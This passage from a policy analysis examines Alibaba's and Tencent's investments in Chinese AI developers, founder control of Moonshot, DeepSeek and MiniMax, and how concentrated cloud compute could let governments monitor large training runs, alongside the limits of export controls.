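A developer that depends on a competitor for money or chips may become less ambitious, or give up. Baichuan and 01.AI, which both took money from Alibaba, have moved away from building their own foundation models. A company with shares in several rivals also has less reason to want a price war among them, because its gains on one holding may be offset by losses on another. Tencent owns shares in all five developers in WireScreen's study.

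The founders of Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax have kept most of the formal power over their companies. WireScreen found that Yang Zhilin held 51.8% of Moonshot's Beijing company in August. Liang Wenfeng held 81.6% of DeepSeek, and the commercial investors in its June round received no votes. At MiniMax, special shares gave the founder 72.1% of the votes when the company listed. Moonshot's records were changing at the time, so Yang's percentage may not last, but Alibaba does not appear able to outvote him.

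If Alibaba is to blame for the failures, it also deserves some credit for the successes. Moonshot had few other sources of $800 million in early 2024. Without that money and the chips that came with it, there might have been one fewer independent developer in 2026, and Qwen would have had less competition. Start-ups did lose independence, but many would probably otherwise have closed or sold themselves outright to a large company.

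Open-weight models make the loss smaller. A team that could never afford to train K3 can download it and improve it, as Cursor did with K2.5. Many companies can therefore keep building AI products, though they depend on someone else to train the next large model. If only three or four companies in China could train such models and one of them stopped publishing its weights, all the others would be affected.

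### A few places to monitor or restrict training

Concentrating compute in a handful of cloud companies could make AI easier to regulate. A government that wanted to know about every large training run could ask those companies instead of inspecting hundreds of developers. Even without seeing what was running, it would notice a customer using 20,000 chips at full speed for a month.

Beijing is in the best position to do this. Alibaba's domestic data centres are under its jurisdiction, and it has already told the large internet companies which Nvidia chips to avoid. WireScreen also traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, the largest being the national social security fund. None of them is a direct shareholder, so they may have little influence over what Moonshot does.

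The US government has to work through companies that want something from it. It can require an exporter to name remote users before it grants a licence, and it blacklisted Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary in November. In June the Defense Department added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, according to WireScreen. Zakaria argues that American cloud companies should also have to identify their Chinese customers, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the export controls work. That would reveal the computing power Chinese customers rent abroad, but not what happens in Alibaba's data centres in China.

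Some developers would also avoid the large cloud companies. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 5,000 H200s, less than 1% of Epoch's estimate for smuggled chips, could finish K3's main training run in about four months. Hiding such a run would be harder than that small share suggests, because most of the chips have to be in one place with a fast network. One smuggler told reporters that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, although Epoch records much larger schemes. Strict monitoring of Alibaba could make it worthwhile for someone to assemble the thousands needed.

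The same records that help a regulator look for dangerous training could also help a government stop a model it dislikes for political reasons, or let Alibaba see what its competitors are planning. If Washington restricted Alibaba's chips to slow Qwen, it could slow Moonshot too. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, neither Washington nor Beijing can undo the training by controlling the chips. Monitoring the few large chip owners would be most useful before a model's release, and only if the training happens on their chips.
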